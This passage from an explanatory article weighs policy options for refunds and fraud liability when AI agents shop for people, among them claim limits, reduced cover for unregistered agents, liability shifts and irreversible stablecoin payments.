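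**Limits on claims per agent**, like the 5% allowance described earlier, would restrain both liars and careless agents. But a careful new agent could exceed the limit through bad luck. If 4% of its orders go wrong on average, it has almost a one-in-five chance of at least two failures in its first 20 orders, a rate of 10% or more. An honest customer could also lose a refund because of claims that strangers had made through the same agent. A limit for each customer, like Capital One's four price-protection claims a year, would avoid that, but a dishonest provider could get around it more easily by spreading claims across its customers.

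If purchases by **unregistered agents** got less protection, the cuts would probably start with voluntary protections, because banks can't remove the legal ones. Card networks could narrow their promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, or the right they give cardholders to dispute charges for faulty goods. Debit card users would lose more than credit card users, who have stronger legal rights.

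Reducing cover also gives agents another reason to hide, since people who used an unregistered agent would lose protection only if they admitted it. American Express's approach has an advantage here because it offers extra cover to customers whose agents identify themselves. This should attract honest developers, but it would not stop an unregistered agent from making ordinary false claims.

**A shift in liability** could do more to make agents careful. When card networks introduced chip cards, they made whichever side had not adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. They could also make a shop pay if it accepted an agent's order without checking the mandate, or make the agent's provider pay if the order broke the mandate. The first rule would hurt small shops that can't check mandates. The second would give providers a reason to prevent mistakes, but users might pay higher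 fees. Wagman doubts that the industry will settle this on its own, because every company writing the standards would prefer another to bear the loss.

Merchants might also try to avoid card disputes. Some people in the crypto industry want agents to pay with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and these payments are usually hard to reverse. A shop could offer an agent $3 off an $84 pair of shoes for paying this way. An agent choosing only by price would accept, and its user would have no chargeback if the shoes never came.
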